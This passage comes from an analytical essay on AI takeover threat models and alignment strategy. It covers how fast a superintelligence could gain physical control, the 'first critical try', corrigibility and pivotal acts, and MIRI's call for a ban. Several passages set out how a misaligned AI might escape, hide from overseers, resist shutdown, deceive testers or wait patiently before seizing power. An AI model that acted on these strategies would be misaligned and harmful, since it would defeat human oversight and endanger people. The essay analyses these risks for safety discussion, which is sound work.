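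| Thinking time in each round | 60 rounds | 12 rounds | 1 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,100 days | 420 days | 35 days |
| 3 days | 480 days | 96 days | 8 days |
| None | 300 days | 60 days | 5 days |

Faster thinking alone can make this project at most seven times as fast, because testing takes 5 of every 35 days. Any further gain requires fewer rounds or quicker tests. The number of rounds depends on how well the designer can predict results and explain failures, which is part of the capability gap, so the size of that gap matters here as much as the speed of thought. A superintelligence that worked like a good engineer running a thousand times faster should still need most of a year for this project, while one that could see at once why a prototype failed should need only weeks.

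The length of a test matters just as much. If each test takes 60 days, because the laboratory has to build a new instrument or grow something, 12 rounds take about two years even if the AI thinks instantly. More laboratory space helps only if the tests don't depend on one another. A laboratory with 60 benches could run 60 independent tests in five days, but if each test depends on the result of the one before, it can use only one bench at a time.

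### How often an AI's design works first time

Nobody can measure how many rounds a superintelligence would need, but we can measure how often current AI gets a physical design right without feedback. In November 2026, OpenAI had its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 design small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that tests with a partner laboratory showed signs of attachment for all five. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 per cent) attached to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

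Results varied widely around the average, from 18 successes on one target to just 1 on another. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rates ranged from about 28 per cent to under 2 per cent.

The model did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the parts of some small antibodies that bind their target, 70 per cent of the new versions still bound it. With three new protein shapes, the rate was 13 per cent. This fits the argument about experiments, since a designer working close to familiar examples can rely on what other people have already measured.

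An 11 per cent success rate is enough if a laboratory can test many designs at once. With 20 designs, the chance that at least one works is about 90 per cent. But if a machine needed ten new parts to all work at the first attempt, its chance of success would be about one in four billion.

A sensible engineer would build such a machine in stages. A laboratory could make 50 versions of each of the ten parts and test all 500 in a single round, which would give it about a 97 per cent chance of finding a working version of every part. This assumes that each design succeeds or fails independently. In practice, if a model is wrong about one target, every design for that target may fail. The laboratory would still need further rounds to make the parts work together, and most of the surprises would probably come then.

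Better design helps most with machines that have many parts. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of working, a machine with 100 parts has a 37 per cent chance of working first time, and one with 1,000 parts almost never does. If the chance for each part rises to 99.99 per cent, the machine with 1,000 parts has a 90 per cent chance of working first time. A designer who makes a hundred times fewer mistakes could therefore skip most of the rounds of testing and redesign that people would need.

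The 11 per cent figure reflects more than GPT-6.2's understanding, because the model designed the shapes but a specialised program proposed the chemical sequences and others helped choose which designs to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, though OpenAI says such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as attachment. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* mentions scientists who suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. One result suggests otherwise, since two sequences proposed for a single new shape differed in 44 places and both showed signs of attachment.

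Attaching to another molecule is also one of the simplest things a protein can do. A part in a molecular factory would have to move, hold its shape and repeat the same action millions of times. So the result shows that AI can already design useful molecules with few rounds of testing, but it isn't evidence that AI could design a molecular factory with so little testing.

### Amodei's five limits

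Other things besides experiments could slow down a superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered them in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the good that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he says that more pilots don't help much if you have run out of planes. He suggests similarly asking how much greater intelligence helps with a particular task, and how soon.

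*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he identified:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
- People may resist a change, or a process may not be able to go ahead without them.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei was mainly thinking about an AI that works with permission, for example to develop medicines. A misaligned AI could ignore safety rules and skip the years of trials that a new drug needs, so the human limit would be weaker in one way. But it might also have to hide from people who would stop it, and an engineering project is much harder to run in secret. The other four limits apply to both kinds of AI, although a clever enough designer might find ways around some of them, for example by building equipment it lacks.

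A post on the blog Marginal Revolution argued that Amodei was still too optimistic about speed, because human failings, laws and institutions hold back progress more than he allowed. This objection matters for medicine and the economy, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts without permission.

Amodei has since become much more worried about the pace of AI, but he still thinks it faces physical limits. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and could control existing robots and laboratory equipment, but might have to wait for the physical world to respond. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was calling on companies to slow down because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, yet it gave AI five to ten years to cure most major diseases. In December,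 *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his line that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar timescale for technology in general. It argues that AI will probably bring a century of progress in less than ten years. At that average pace, a technology that people would have needed 20 years to develop would take less than two. Progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science, and least in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

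### Physical power without new technology

A superintelligence might not need molecular machines, because it could use the people and equipment that already exist. The simplest way is to persuade people or pay them. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials and giving directions to humans, and a system that earns money online could hire workers who don't know who employs them. But workers can refuse or go to the police, and governments can freeze bank accounts. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union without inventing anything, but it took him years, and he began with a senior post in the ruling party.

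Taking over machines would be quicker. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned AI agents could create lasting botnets, networks of computers under an intruder's control. These could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A botnet would give an AI computing power and places for copies of it to survive after its developers switched off the original. But it would give the AI very little control over matter, because most computers aren't attached to anything that can dig, lift or build.

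The third way is to build robots that build more robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss what they call an industrial explosion, in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines make copies of themselves without human labour, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives. Molecular machinery lets an AI avoid building up an industry in Yudkowsky's sketch, whereas in Forethought's account a huge automated industry comes first and then develops the molecular machinery.

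Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software, because a second robot factory can be an exact copy of the first, whereas each advance in software needs a new idea. They also discuss how far natural resources would limit growth and the case for an economy that doubles every week.

Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten weeks at one doubling a week or ten years at one a year. Growth would probably start slowly and speed up. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, all ten take about four and a half years. The first three take almost two and a half years, and the tenth takes only seven weeks. An industrial explosion could therefore be very fast by the end and still give several years of visible warning.

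*Toward deep automation*, an essay in Drexler's newsletter, argues that humanoid robots are the wrong tool for advanced manufacturing. The great advance of the Industrial Revolution was steam-driven machinery that could move itself. If Drexler is right, the number of humanoid robots is a poor measure of how close industry is to running without people.

### The problem of supply lines

All these routes depend on a working economy. AI chips come from a supply chain that crosses many countries, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and maintenance workers. If an AI killed or disabled most people before it could replace them, the electricity grid would probably fail within days and most of the AI's computers would stop. On this view, becoming self-sufficient would be harder for an AI than defeating people.

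Molecular manufacturing would remove almost all of this difficulty. An AI that could make chips, solar panels and more machinery out of local raw materials would no longer need ships, mines or factories in other countries. Many accounts of sudden takeover assume, often implicitly, that a superintelligence can make logistics trivial in this way. If it can't, takeover becomes much harder, because the AI has to acquire a lot of equipment first, which gives people a chance to notice and stop it.

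Critics of the argument reply that an AI could survive on very little. Solar panels last for decades, and the world is full of chips that a few robots could salvage. With no people left to compete against, the AI could rebuild industry slowly, using simple methods that no company would pay for today. This seems possible in principle, but it would require robots that can repair almost anything, including one another, and AI still lags behind people at much ordinary physical work. The AI would also have to give up nearly all its computing power for a long time, and the plan would depend on nothing essential breaking.

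An AI that wanted to be sure of winning would do better to wait. People are already trying to automate factories, power stations and mines, and the AI could behave well until they had finished. The logistics argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt a takeover within weeks than to doubt one within 20 years.

### Which dangers need fine-grained control

A misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need precise control of matter to do terrible harm. *Making Nanobots*, which is sceptical about rapid nanotechnology, accepts that there are probably far easier ways to kill almost everyone, but argues that most of them would leave the AI with no way to get more chips or power. This offers some protection, but only if the AI plans carefully for its own future.

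An AI wouldn't need precise control of matter to escape from its developers either, since copies on other people's computers would be enough. Nor would it need such control to gain great influence over governments and companies, whether through the manipulation Bostrom had in mind or because people come to rely on it. In all these cases the AI still depends on human labour, which people can refuse.

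To do without people, an AI needs either automated industry or something like molecular manufacturing. Automated industry takes years to build unless people have already built most of it, and everyone can see it. In a world that still runs on human labour, only something like molecular manufacturing could plausibly make an AI independent within weeks of becoming superintelligent. Precise control of matter would therefore have more effect on how much time and warning people get than on whether a takeover could happen at all.

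*Making Nanobots* argues that developers could choose to delay molecular machinery by years, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. Experiments need laboratories, suppliers and staff, which are easier to watch than calculations in a data centre. The post predicts that this protection will weaken over the coming decades as factories become more automated, robots improve and scientists learn more about molecular machines. If so, a superintelligence that arrives suddenly in the next few years would still need people to do physical work, while one that arrives after 20 years of gradual automation might not.

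## If all of it is true, what must an alignment plan achieve?

If all four claims are true, one project's AI becomes vastly superhuman within weeks, soon learns to arrange matter precisely, and has no rival. Even then, an alignment plan doesn't have to produce a perfect result. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for an AI that did some hugely useful job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought current methods couldn't achieve even this.

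He didn't think the problem was impossible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they need time and repeated failures to find those methods, and a fast takeoff would allow neither.

### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time a misaligned system could take over. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design molecular machines and has permission to build them, and one that can break into enough computers to build a more capable successor. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if alignment fails on the first critical try, everyone may be dead before anyone can correct the mistake.

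Engineers depend heavily on being able to try again. Suppose each idea for aligning a superintelligence has a one in ten chance of working. People who can try 30 ideas in turn have about a 96 per cent chance of finding one that works, compared with 10 per cent for people who get a single try.

An alignment plan must work the first time because an AI that is far more capable than humans, can control matter precisely and has no rivals could take over so completely that nobody could undo it. This requirement depends less on speed. Even if AI took ten years to become powerful enough, there would still be a first day on which it could take over, though people would have had longer to prepare.

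Rival AIs might not help much either. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group that could do so by coordinating. He wants people to ensure that no AI can ever take over alone. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may take superintelligent defenders, and the hacker and the defenders could then take over together. People could even lose control to AIs that never coordinate, if enough of them seek power at about the same time. Two escapes in the same week would be harder to handle than two escapes six months apart, which would give people time to deal with the first AI before the second got out.

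Carlsmith also points out that a critical try need not be dangerous. Drinking from a bottle of water is one, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but it almost never does. The first-try argument shows that a failure would be final, but showing that failure is likely requires a further argument.

### Why tests may not carry over

That further argument is mostly that developers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over, and a method that works on those may fail on a stronger one.

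One reason is that a powerful system has different options. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a patient thief would pay back the ten. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the same point about a candidate for high office who behaves well in a board game while you watch. The person's character doesn't have to change between the test and the real situation.

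Greater intelligence could also create new problems. Yudkowsky compares training an AI with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants. For most of human history, people's desires served that end fairly well. Then contraception let people satisfy the same desires without having children. The mismatch appeared late and spread quickly. But this is a single case, and AI developers can look ahead and make corrections, while natural selection can't. The comparison shows that good behaviour can break down as intelligence grows, but not how likely that is for AI.

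Yudkowsky also guesses how many problems would appear too late. One of them is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else, he assumes that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence, so about half of the problems would appear after it.

Deception has since appeared in systems too weak to do much harm with it. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model hid its secret instructions during tests and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. By Yudkowsky's own guess, at least half of the problems should therefore appear while people can still study them safely. MIRI is less encouraged, because early attempts at deception are so clumsy that some observers conclude there is nothing to fear.

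The worry about testing alignment on weaker systems depends on how large the capability gap is between them and a superintelligence, and how quickly AI closes it. A larger gap makes the test systems less like the superintelligence, while a faster transition leaves fewer intermediate systems to test on and means several new problems may appear at once.

### How much can people practise?

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argued that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, and complained that other researchers keep answering as if he had said people can learn nothing from them. He illustrated his argument with three historical failures.

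The first is NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers couldn't repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. A method for correcting mistakes can't fix a mistake that breaks the method itself. A mistake could similarly disable an AI's off switch or the process for retraining it.

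NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to go into orbit around Mars, most likely because fuel vapours leaked and built up in its pipes during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience with earlier probes, had run tests on Earth and knew the physics very well, but none of this reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through faster, and France had no second chance to build the line.

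In the comments, alignment researcher Sam Marks agrees that there will be critical tries. But he thinks the chance of disaster depends heavily on what people do with weaker AIs first, such as studying how to align them, protecting the world against attack and getting them to do useful safety research. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much this practice helps, and Marks says the post gives him no reason to change his estimate. A reader of *Irretrievability* quotes an earlier passage in which Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating "you get one critical try" with "you can't learn anything before it".

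The two sides can agree that practice is valuable and still disagree about whether it would be enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers have to solve 20 problems, and each one they miss has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. With no practice, the chance of survival is about one in a million. If practice lets them solve 18, the chance is about 260,000 times higher, at 25 per cent, but everyone still probably dies. If it lets them solve all 20, everyone lives. The dispute is about the problems that practice would leave unsolved, and nobody knows how many there are or how deadly each would be.

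We can't get those numbers from history, because it contains successes too. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar but less dangerous conditions. Even Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that Germany also had only one try at invading France in 1940, and it won. A misaligned AI might likewise get only one try at taking over, and could fail. The commenter doubts that a failed attempt would help for long, since people might not manage to prevent the next one.

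Some people hope to rehearse the critical try. *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers raising AIs inside a simulated world where they could misbehave without hurting anyone. A sceptic there asks whether the AIs would still behave well after discovering that the world was fake. The proposal's defender answers that the simulated AIs would never have to leave, because developers would reuse only the design that had worked. This would allow far more practice than cautious tests in the real world, but a design can succeed in the simulation for reasons that don't hold outside it.

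Yudkowsky's case is stronger if all four claims are true. According to Marks, the value of practice depends partly on how long people have with weaker AIs and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. A fast takeoff shortens that time, and a large gap between the weaker and stronger AIs reduces the resemblance. Many of the critics expect neither, so their confidence that practice will help doesn't apply if both happen.

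### Goals that stay safe with enormous power

A weak system that misunderstands its instructions does limited damage, because it can't bring about most of the harmful outcomes that would satisfy them. A more powerful system lacks this protection. Suppose that one in a million outcomes would satisfy an instruction perfectly and be a disaster for people. A system that can choose among 100 outcomes has about a 0.01 per cent chance of having such an option. One that can choose among a billion has about a thousand of them, and if these disastrous outcomes score even slightly better than the harmless ones, it will pick a disastrous one.

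Precise physical control makes this much worse because it lets the AI build things that would otherwise be only theoretical possibilities. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns what a smile is from photographs. Nothing in the photographs identifies which of their features matters, so a living, happy face fits the examples, but a microscopic picture of a smiling face might too. An AI that can only tell jokes has to produce smiles by amusing people, whereas one that can arrange atoms could cover the planet with tiny smiling pictures.

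Developers can't ensure a good outcome by judging the AI on what they see. Whatever picture they want a webcam to show, some terrible arrangement of the world would also produce it. A system with little power has to produce the picture in the ordinary way, but one that can control matter precisely could use the terrible arrangement instead.

A more powerful AI would also have larger side effects. MIRI warns that self-copying machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone, even if the AI wasn't hostile to people. Its instructions would therefore have to cover everything people care about and take for granted, such as the temperature of the oceans.

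This standard for goals depends on both the capability gap and physical control. The AI can think of more strange solutions when the gap is larger, and carry out more of them when it has more control over matter. If it still needed human workers, some might notice they were building something monstrous and refuse to continue.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky invented a small task to show what controlling such a system would involve. The AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that can do it must be capable enough to be dangerous. Its developers have managed to direct it if it makes strawberries and not something else, and to make it stop if it then does nothing.

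Getting the AI to stop may be the hardest part. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a commenter explains how the task could lead to a takeover. The work might need decades of progress in materials science and nanotechnology, and a nuclear war could interrupt it. An AI that cares only about the strawberries will take over the world if that makes it more likely to finish than leaving people in charge. The motive remains after the strawberries are made, because the AI can still build better microscopes to raise its certainty that they match from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and can then guard the plate.

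*Identify goal concept*, a page from Yudkowsky's online encyclopaedia Arbital, suggests combining a limited task with other safeguards. The AI could stick to ordinary methods (conservatism), keep its side effects small (low impact) or settle for a good enough result (mild optimisation). All three are hard to define. For example, an AI that minimised all its effects might hide the finished strawberries, because showing them to biologists would change the course of biology.

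Critics think the task is unnatural and perhaps harder than anything people need. A kind AI would fail it, because about two people die every second and it would want to help them. It may also be easier to give an AI broad affections than a single narrow aim, since plenty of people grow up caring about dogs but nobody grows up wanting only to copy one strawberry. Defenders reply that the task resembles the job they want done, a very difficult piece of physical engineering with no meddling elsewhere. The task is a fair test if the goal is an AI that does one dangerous job, but a poor one if the goal is an AI that shares human values.

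### The deadline

Developers would also have to finish the work before takeoff starts. If the remaining research would take people five years and takeoff lasts four months, even a tenfold speed-up from AI would leave them two months short. And they would have to trust the AI that did the research before they had solved the problem of trusting AI. MIRI thinks plans that rely on AI for safety research are unsound. A commenter on *Irretrievability* thinks these plans offer most of the hope, and that the greatest danger comes when people hand the research over to AI. If so, the deadline would come earlier, but people would have to trust a system weaker and more familiar than a superintelligence.

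The deadline comes mainly from the speed of takeoff, but rivals can impose a second one. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A leader with an enormous but temporary advantage has to use it before the others catch up.

### Asking what humanity would want

Yudkowsky's early answer was to find a goal good enough that a superintelligence could safely use it to run the future. Nobody can write down everything that people value, and a list written in 2004 would preserve the mistakes of its time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. Suppose a man chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, the man wants box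 B.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to the whole of humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they would like to have, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that converged. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that, after such reflection, nearly everyone might still not want to be turned into paperclips.

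The proposal fits the four claims well. If one system will control everything, its goal should still be good at any level of power. An AI following CEV is meant to correct errors in its instructions, while an AI with an ordinary goal would carry them out. But people's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky thought writing such a program with ordinary programming skills was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

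A mistake in building the AI would also be very hard to correct. People couldn't overrule it, by design, because it is supposed to know what they want better than they do. If it wrongly concluded that people would be happier without bodies, it could treat their protests as a sign of how little they understood.

Yudkowsky expected to improve on the paper within weeks, and later added a note that doing so had taken two days. The broad idea lasted longer, but his view of when to use it changed. By 2022 he thought CEV was far too complicated for a first try, because developers could neither write it by hand nor reliably teach it to an AI. Arbital describes CEV as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are "extremely confident" that you can align the AI on complicated targets. With CEV postponed, people needed some way to survive until they could use it.

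### Doing one thing and stopping

A pivotal act is a single action, done with a powerful AI, that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI wouldn't have to understand everything people value. It would only have to do one enormous job and then let its developers switch it off. Humanity could then take as long as it liked to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

The job has to be enormous because one safe system doesn't make the next one safe. A pivotal act would end the series of dangerous systems. If the series continues, the risk from each new system has to shrink quickly, as a commenter on *Irretrievability* points out. If the risk is 1/2 for the first dangerous system, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on, the chance of surviving 99 of them is 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never falls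 below one half.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that people use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required, because he thinks the realistic options are too politically unacceptable to discuss. He also argues that no pivotal act is within reach of an AI weak enough to be safe. If such an AI could stop every other AI project, people could probably find a way to do it themselves, and they haven't.

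This argument is weaker than the one about first tries, because an AI can be useful by working quickly and doing a lot of work without being cleverer than people. Yudkowsky adds that humans couldn't check a pivotal plan before carrying it out. Mathematics in 2026 is a partial counterexample, because AI has found proofs that people couldn't find and a computer can check them. But nobody has a similar way to check a plan for stopping a rival laboratory.

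The plan also needs an AI that is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI tried to describe such an AI mathematically and failed. The difficulty appears even in a simple case. Suppose an AI values finishing its job at 10. If it values being switched off at 9, it will try to stop people from pressing the switch, and if at 11, it will try to get them to press it. At exactly 10 it doesn't care, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching a good calculator that 222 + 222 = 555. The training may work on the examples it covers, but he expects it to fail on new problems because it contradicts everything else the AI has learned.

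Davis (2026) notes that Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models use "corrigibility" more loosely, to mean a habit of deferring to human judgement that developers hope to train. On this view, developers don't need the mathematical breakthrough MIRI was looking for. People defer to one another every day without a theory of deference, so this is a reasonable hope for current systems. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which is about whether the habit would survive in a system far more capable than any that developers had trained it in.

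### The case against pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to shut down everyone else's AI by force, even years before it could do so. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would begin to suspect one another. Rival laboratories would learn of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their safety and try to build AI faster. If the laboratory did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, using a system that might be deceiving it.

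Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts has a gap. He agrees that unsafe AI could kill everyone, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets them, but he doesn't think it follows that the first laboratory to succeed must stop the others itself. Before it succeeds, that laboratory will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those people can then help regulate AI. Critch accepts that humanity should have ways to disable dangerous computers in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI laboratories to control those methods. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel published two months later, he suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course together, with less extreme risks than a single act.

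According to a reader's summary under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky answered that Critch's own example, a kind of worldwide immune system against dangerous AI, would also require politically unthinkable steps. Other defenders said that a general distrust of heroic solutions gives no guidance in the rare situation that needs one, and that people should at least be free to discuss such plans. About a year after Critch's first post, one commenter wrote that events had counted somewhat against their earlier comment, because governments had moved slightly closer to banning AI research, though a ban did not look likely.

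Critch is right that a secret plan to disable everyone else's computers would make laboratories and governments behave more dangerously. A nuclear-armed country that suddenly lost its data centres might well think it was under attack. But his alternative needs time, because outsiders have to see the evidence, believe it and pass laws. If takeoff lasts three weeks, governments will have to do most of their work before it starts.

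### Not building it

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the simplest response, deciding not to build dangerous AI, wouldn't work because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thought an agreement among the big companies would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

Three years later he and MIRI were asking for something very close to that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. In an introduction written independently of the book, MIRI calls for a worldwide halt until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. It wants governments to start with an "off switch" for advanced AI.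 They would track the hardware, confine the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive response above 90 per cent, based on their own judgement rather than a calculation.

MIRI moved to a ban because it had lost hope in the alternatives, though it still thought a ban would be very difficult. CEV was too complicated for a first try. A pivotal act needed a corrigible AI, which MIRI had failed to design even on paper. MIRI now thinks that alignment could take several generations of researchers, and no lead over a rival lasts that long. Like a pivotal act, a ban would stop everyone from building a dangerous system, but governments would impose it openly and without a superintelligence. MIRI has come much closer to Critch's view of who should act. In April 2026, Yudkowsky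 published a post titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

The change also affects whether it matters who wins a race. With a pivotal act, it matters a great deal that a careful project finishes first. If nobody can align the system, the winner dies with everyone else, so being first has no benefit. This conclusion depends more on the difficulty of alignment than on a fast takeoff. Speed mainly affects when people have to stop. If AI could go from human level to superintelligence in weeks, people couldn't safely wait to see the danger before stopping.

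A ban has to keep getting stricter if algorithms keep improving. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and the number falls by two-thirds every year, in line with recent gains in software efficiency. After five years it needs about 400 chips, and after ten years about two. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they can't search every home for two. This is why MIRI wants to halt the research as well as limit the hardware, although research is much harder to monitor.

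Most failures of a ban would leave people alive to repair it. For example, if inspectors find an illegal data centre halfway through training a model, governments can close it and tighten the rules. A faster takeoff would give them fewer such chances, because inspectors would have only weeks to find a project that needs only weeks to go from an ordinary model to a superintelligence. A reader of *Irretrievability* objects that a ban would also get only one try, which is partly true because a single secret project could defeat it.

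## Which parts of the plan change if one assumption fails?

The strictest plan has to align an AI at the first attempt, before takeoff starts, with goals that stay safe at any level of power. These demands come from different assumptions, so if one of the four assumptions is false, some of the demands disappear but others remain.

If the AI is not much more capable than human experts, its goals no longer have to be safe for a system that can do almost anything. Experts can still check most of its work, and it can't count on outwitting everyone who is watching. But millions of hostile expert-level copies working day and night could still be as dangerous as a hostile country.

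A slow takeoff removes the deadline, but there is still a first critical try. The longer takeoff lasts, the more power people will have handed to AIs, which could misuse it, before the most capable systems arrive. Carlsmith describes a range of ways to lose control. At one extreme, an AI locked in a laboratory escapes and seizes everything by its own efforts. At the other, people have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies, and then the AIs stop obeying.

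If an AI can't control matter precisely, it can't stop depending on human workers within weeks, and it can't satisfy its instructions by rebuilding the planet atom by atom. It can still break into computers and manipulate people.

Having many comparable systems can raise or lower the risk. Imagine six companies whose systems each have a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. If any one of them could do irreversible harm alone, the chance that at least one turns is 47 per cent. If a takeover needs at least four of the six, the chance that enough of them turn is about 0.1 per cent. Both figures assume that the systems fail independently, but companies copy one another's methods. If the systems share a flaw that makes either all six turn or none, the chance is 10 per cent in both cases.

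| Assumption that fails | Demands that fall away or weaken | Demands that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Goals that are safe at any level of power; judging work no human can follow | Preventing deception, theft and sabotage by millions of expert-level copies |
| Quick crossing | Finishing all the research before takeoff starts | Getting it right on the first system that could take over; finding problems that don't show |
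| Precise physical control | Preparing to lose everything within weeks; ruling out bizarre physical outcomes | Securing computers; stopping AI from recruiting people; watching factories and laboratories |
| One system far ahead | Relying on one system's goals to settle the whole future | Making every leading system safe enough; preventing collusion and reckless racing |

### Why the assumptions rarely fail alone

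Anyone who changes their mind about the gap should usually change their mind about physical control too. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of gaining precise control of matter within a year if the gap is large, and a 5 per cent chance if it is small. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the gap is large, their overall estimate for precise control is 12 per cent. If they raise the chance of a large gap to 80 per cent because of this year's mathematics, that estimate rises to 33 per cent, even though they have learned nothing new about chemistry.

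The size of the gap also determines how dangerous a short crossing is. As an illustration with invented numbers, a large gap might contain 24 new alignment problems and a small one three. If AI crosses the large gap in eight years, developers meet a new problem every four months on average, but if it crosses in four months, they meet six a month. Crossing the small gap in four months brings only three problems, and a slightly superhuman system is less likely to make a mistake permanent.

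Many arguments about speed are therefore partly about the size of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Two people might agree that AI will soon make research ten times as fast. If one thinks closing the gap would take three years of research at the old pace, and the other thinks it would take 30, the first will expect it to take under four months and the second will expect three years. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how much research is needed. Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover also rest largely on his view of the gap.

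This doesn't explain every dispute. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to go far beyond people, but they still disagreed about whether it would get there in small steps.

### Fast inside the data centre, slow outside

AI research might accelerate rapidly inside data centres while factories, hospitals and laboratories change only a little faster than usual. Late 2026 looks more like the start of this case than of any other, since AI has transformed mathematics and sped up its own development but still lags at ordinary physical work. Chan and colleagues think even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much. They point to the supply chains that specialised materials need, as well as delays of the kind Amodei listed.

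Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence between January and April 2028, but the machines it would need to replace human labour aren't ready until 2033. Different people would get very different amounts of useful time from that gap of roughly five years.

Alignment researchers get four months with systems near human level. After that they can keep studying the AI, but it may be deceiving them, and it is better at deception than they are at detecting it. The extra years help them only if the system stays contained.

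Governments could have most of the five years to act, because power stations and chip factories still need workers and inspectors can visit them, but only if governments know that the crossing has happened. Companies use their best systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research. If officials find out in 2030, they have three years left. A misaligned AI also has the five years, and could behave well while people automate the factories it will need.

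People who defend computer networks may get no extra time, but AI can help them as much as it helps attackers. Chan and colleagues suggest that threats and defences in digital fields could both move at AI speed, but add that human organisations can slow the defence. For example, an AI might write a fix in a minute, but a hospital might take a month to install it.

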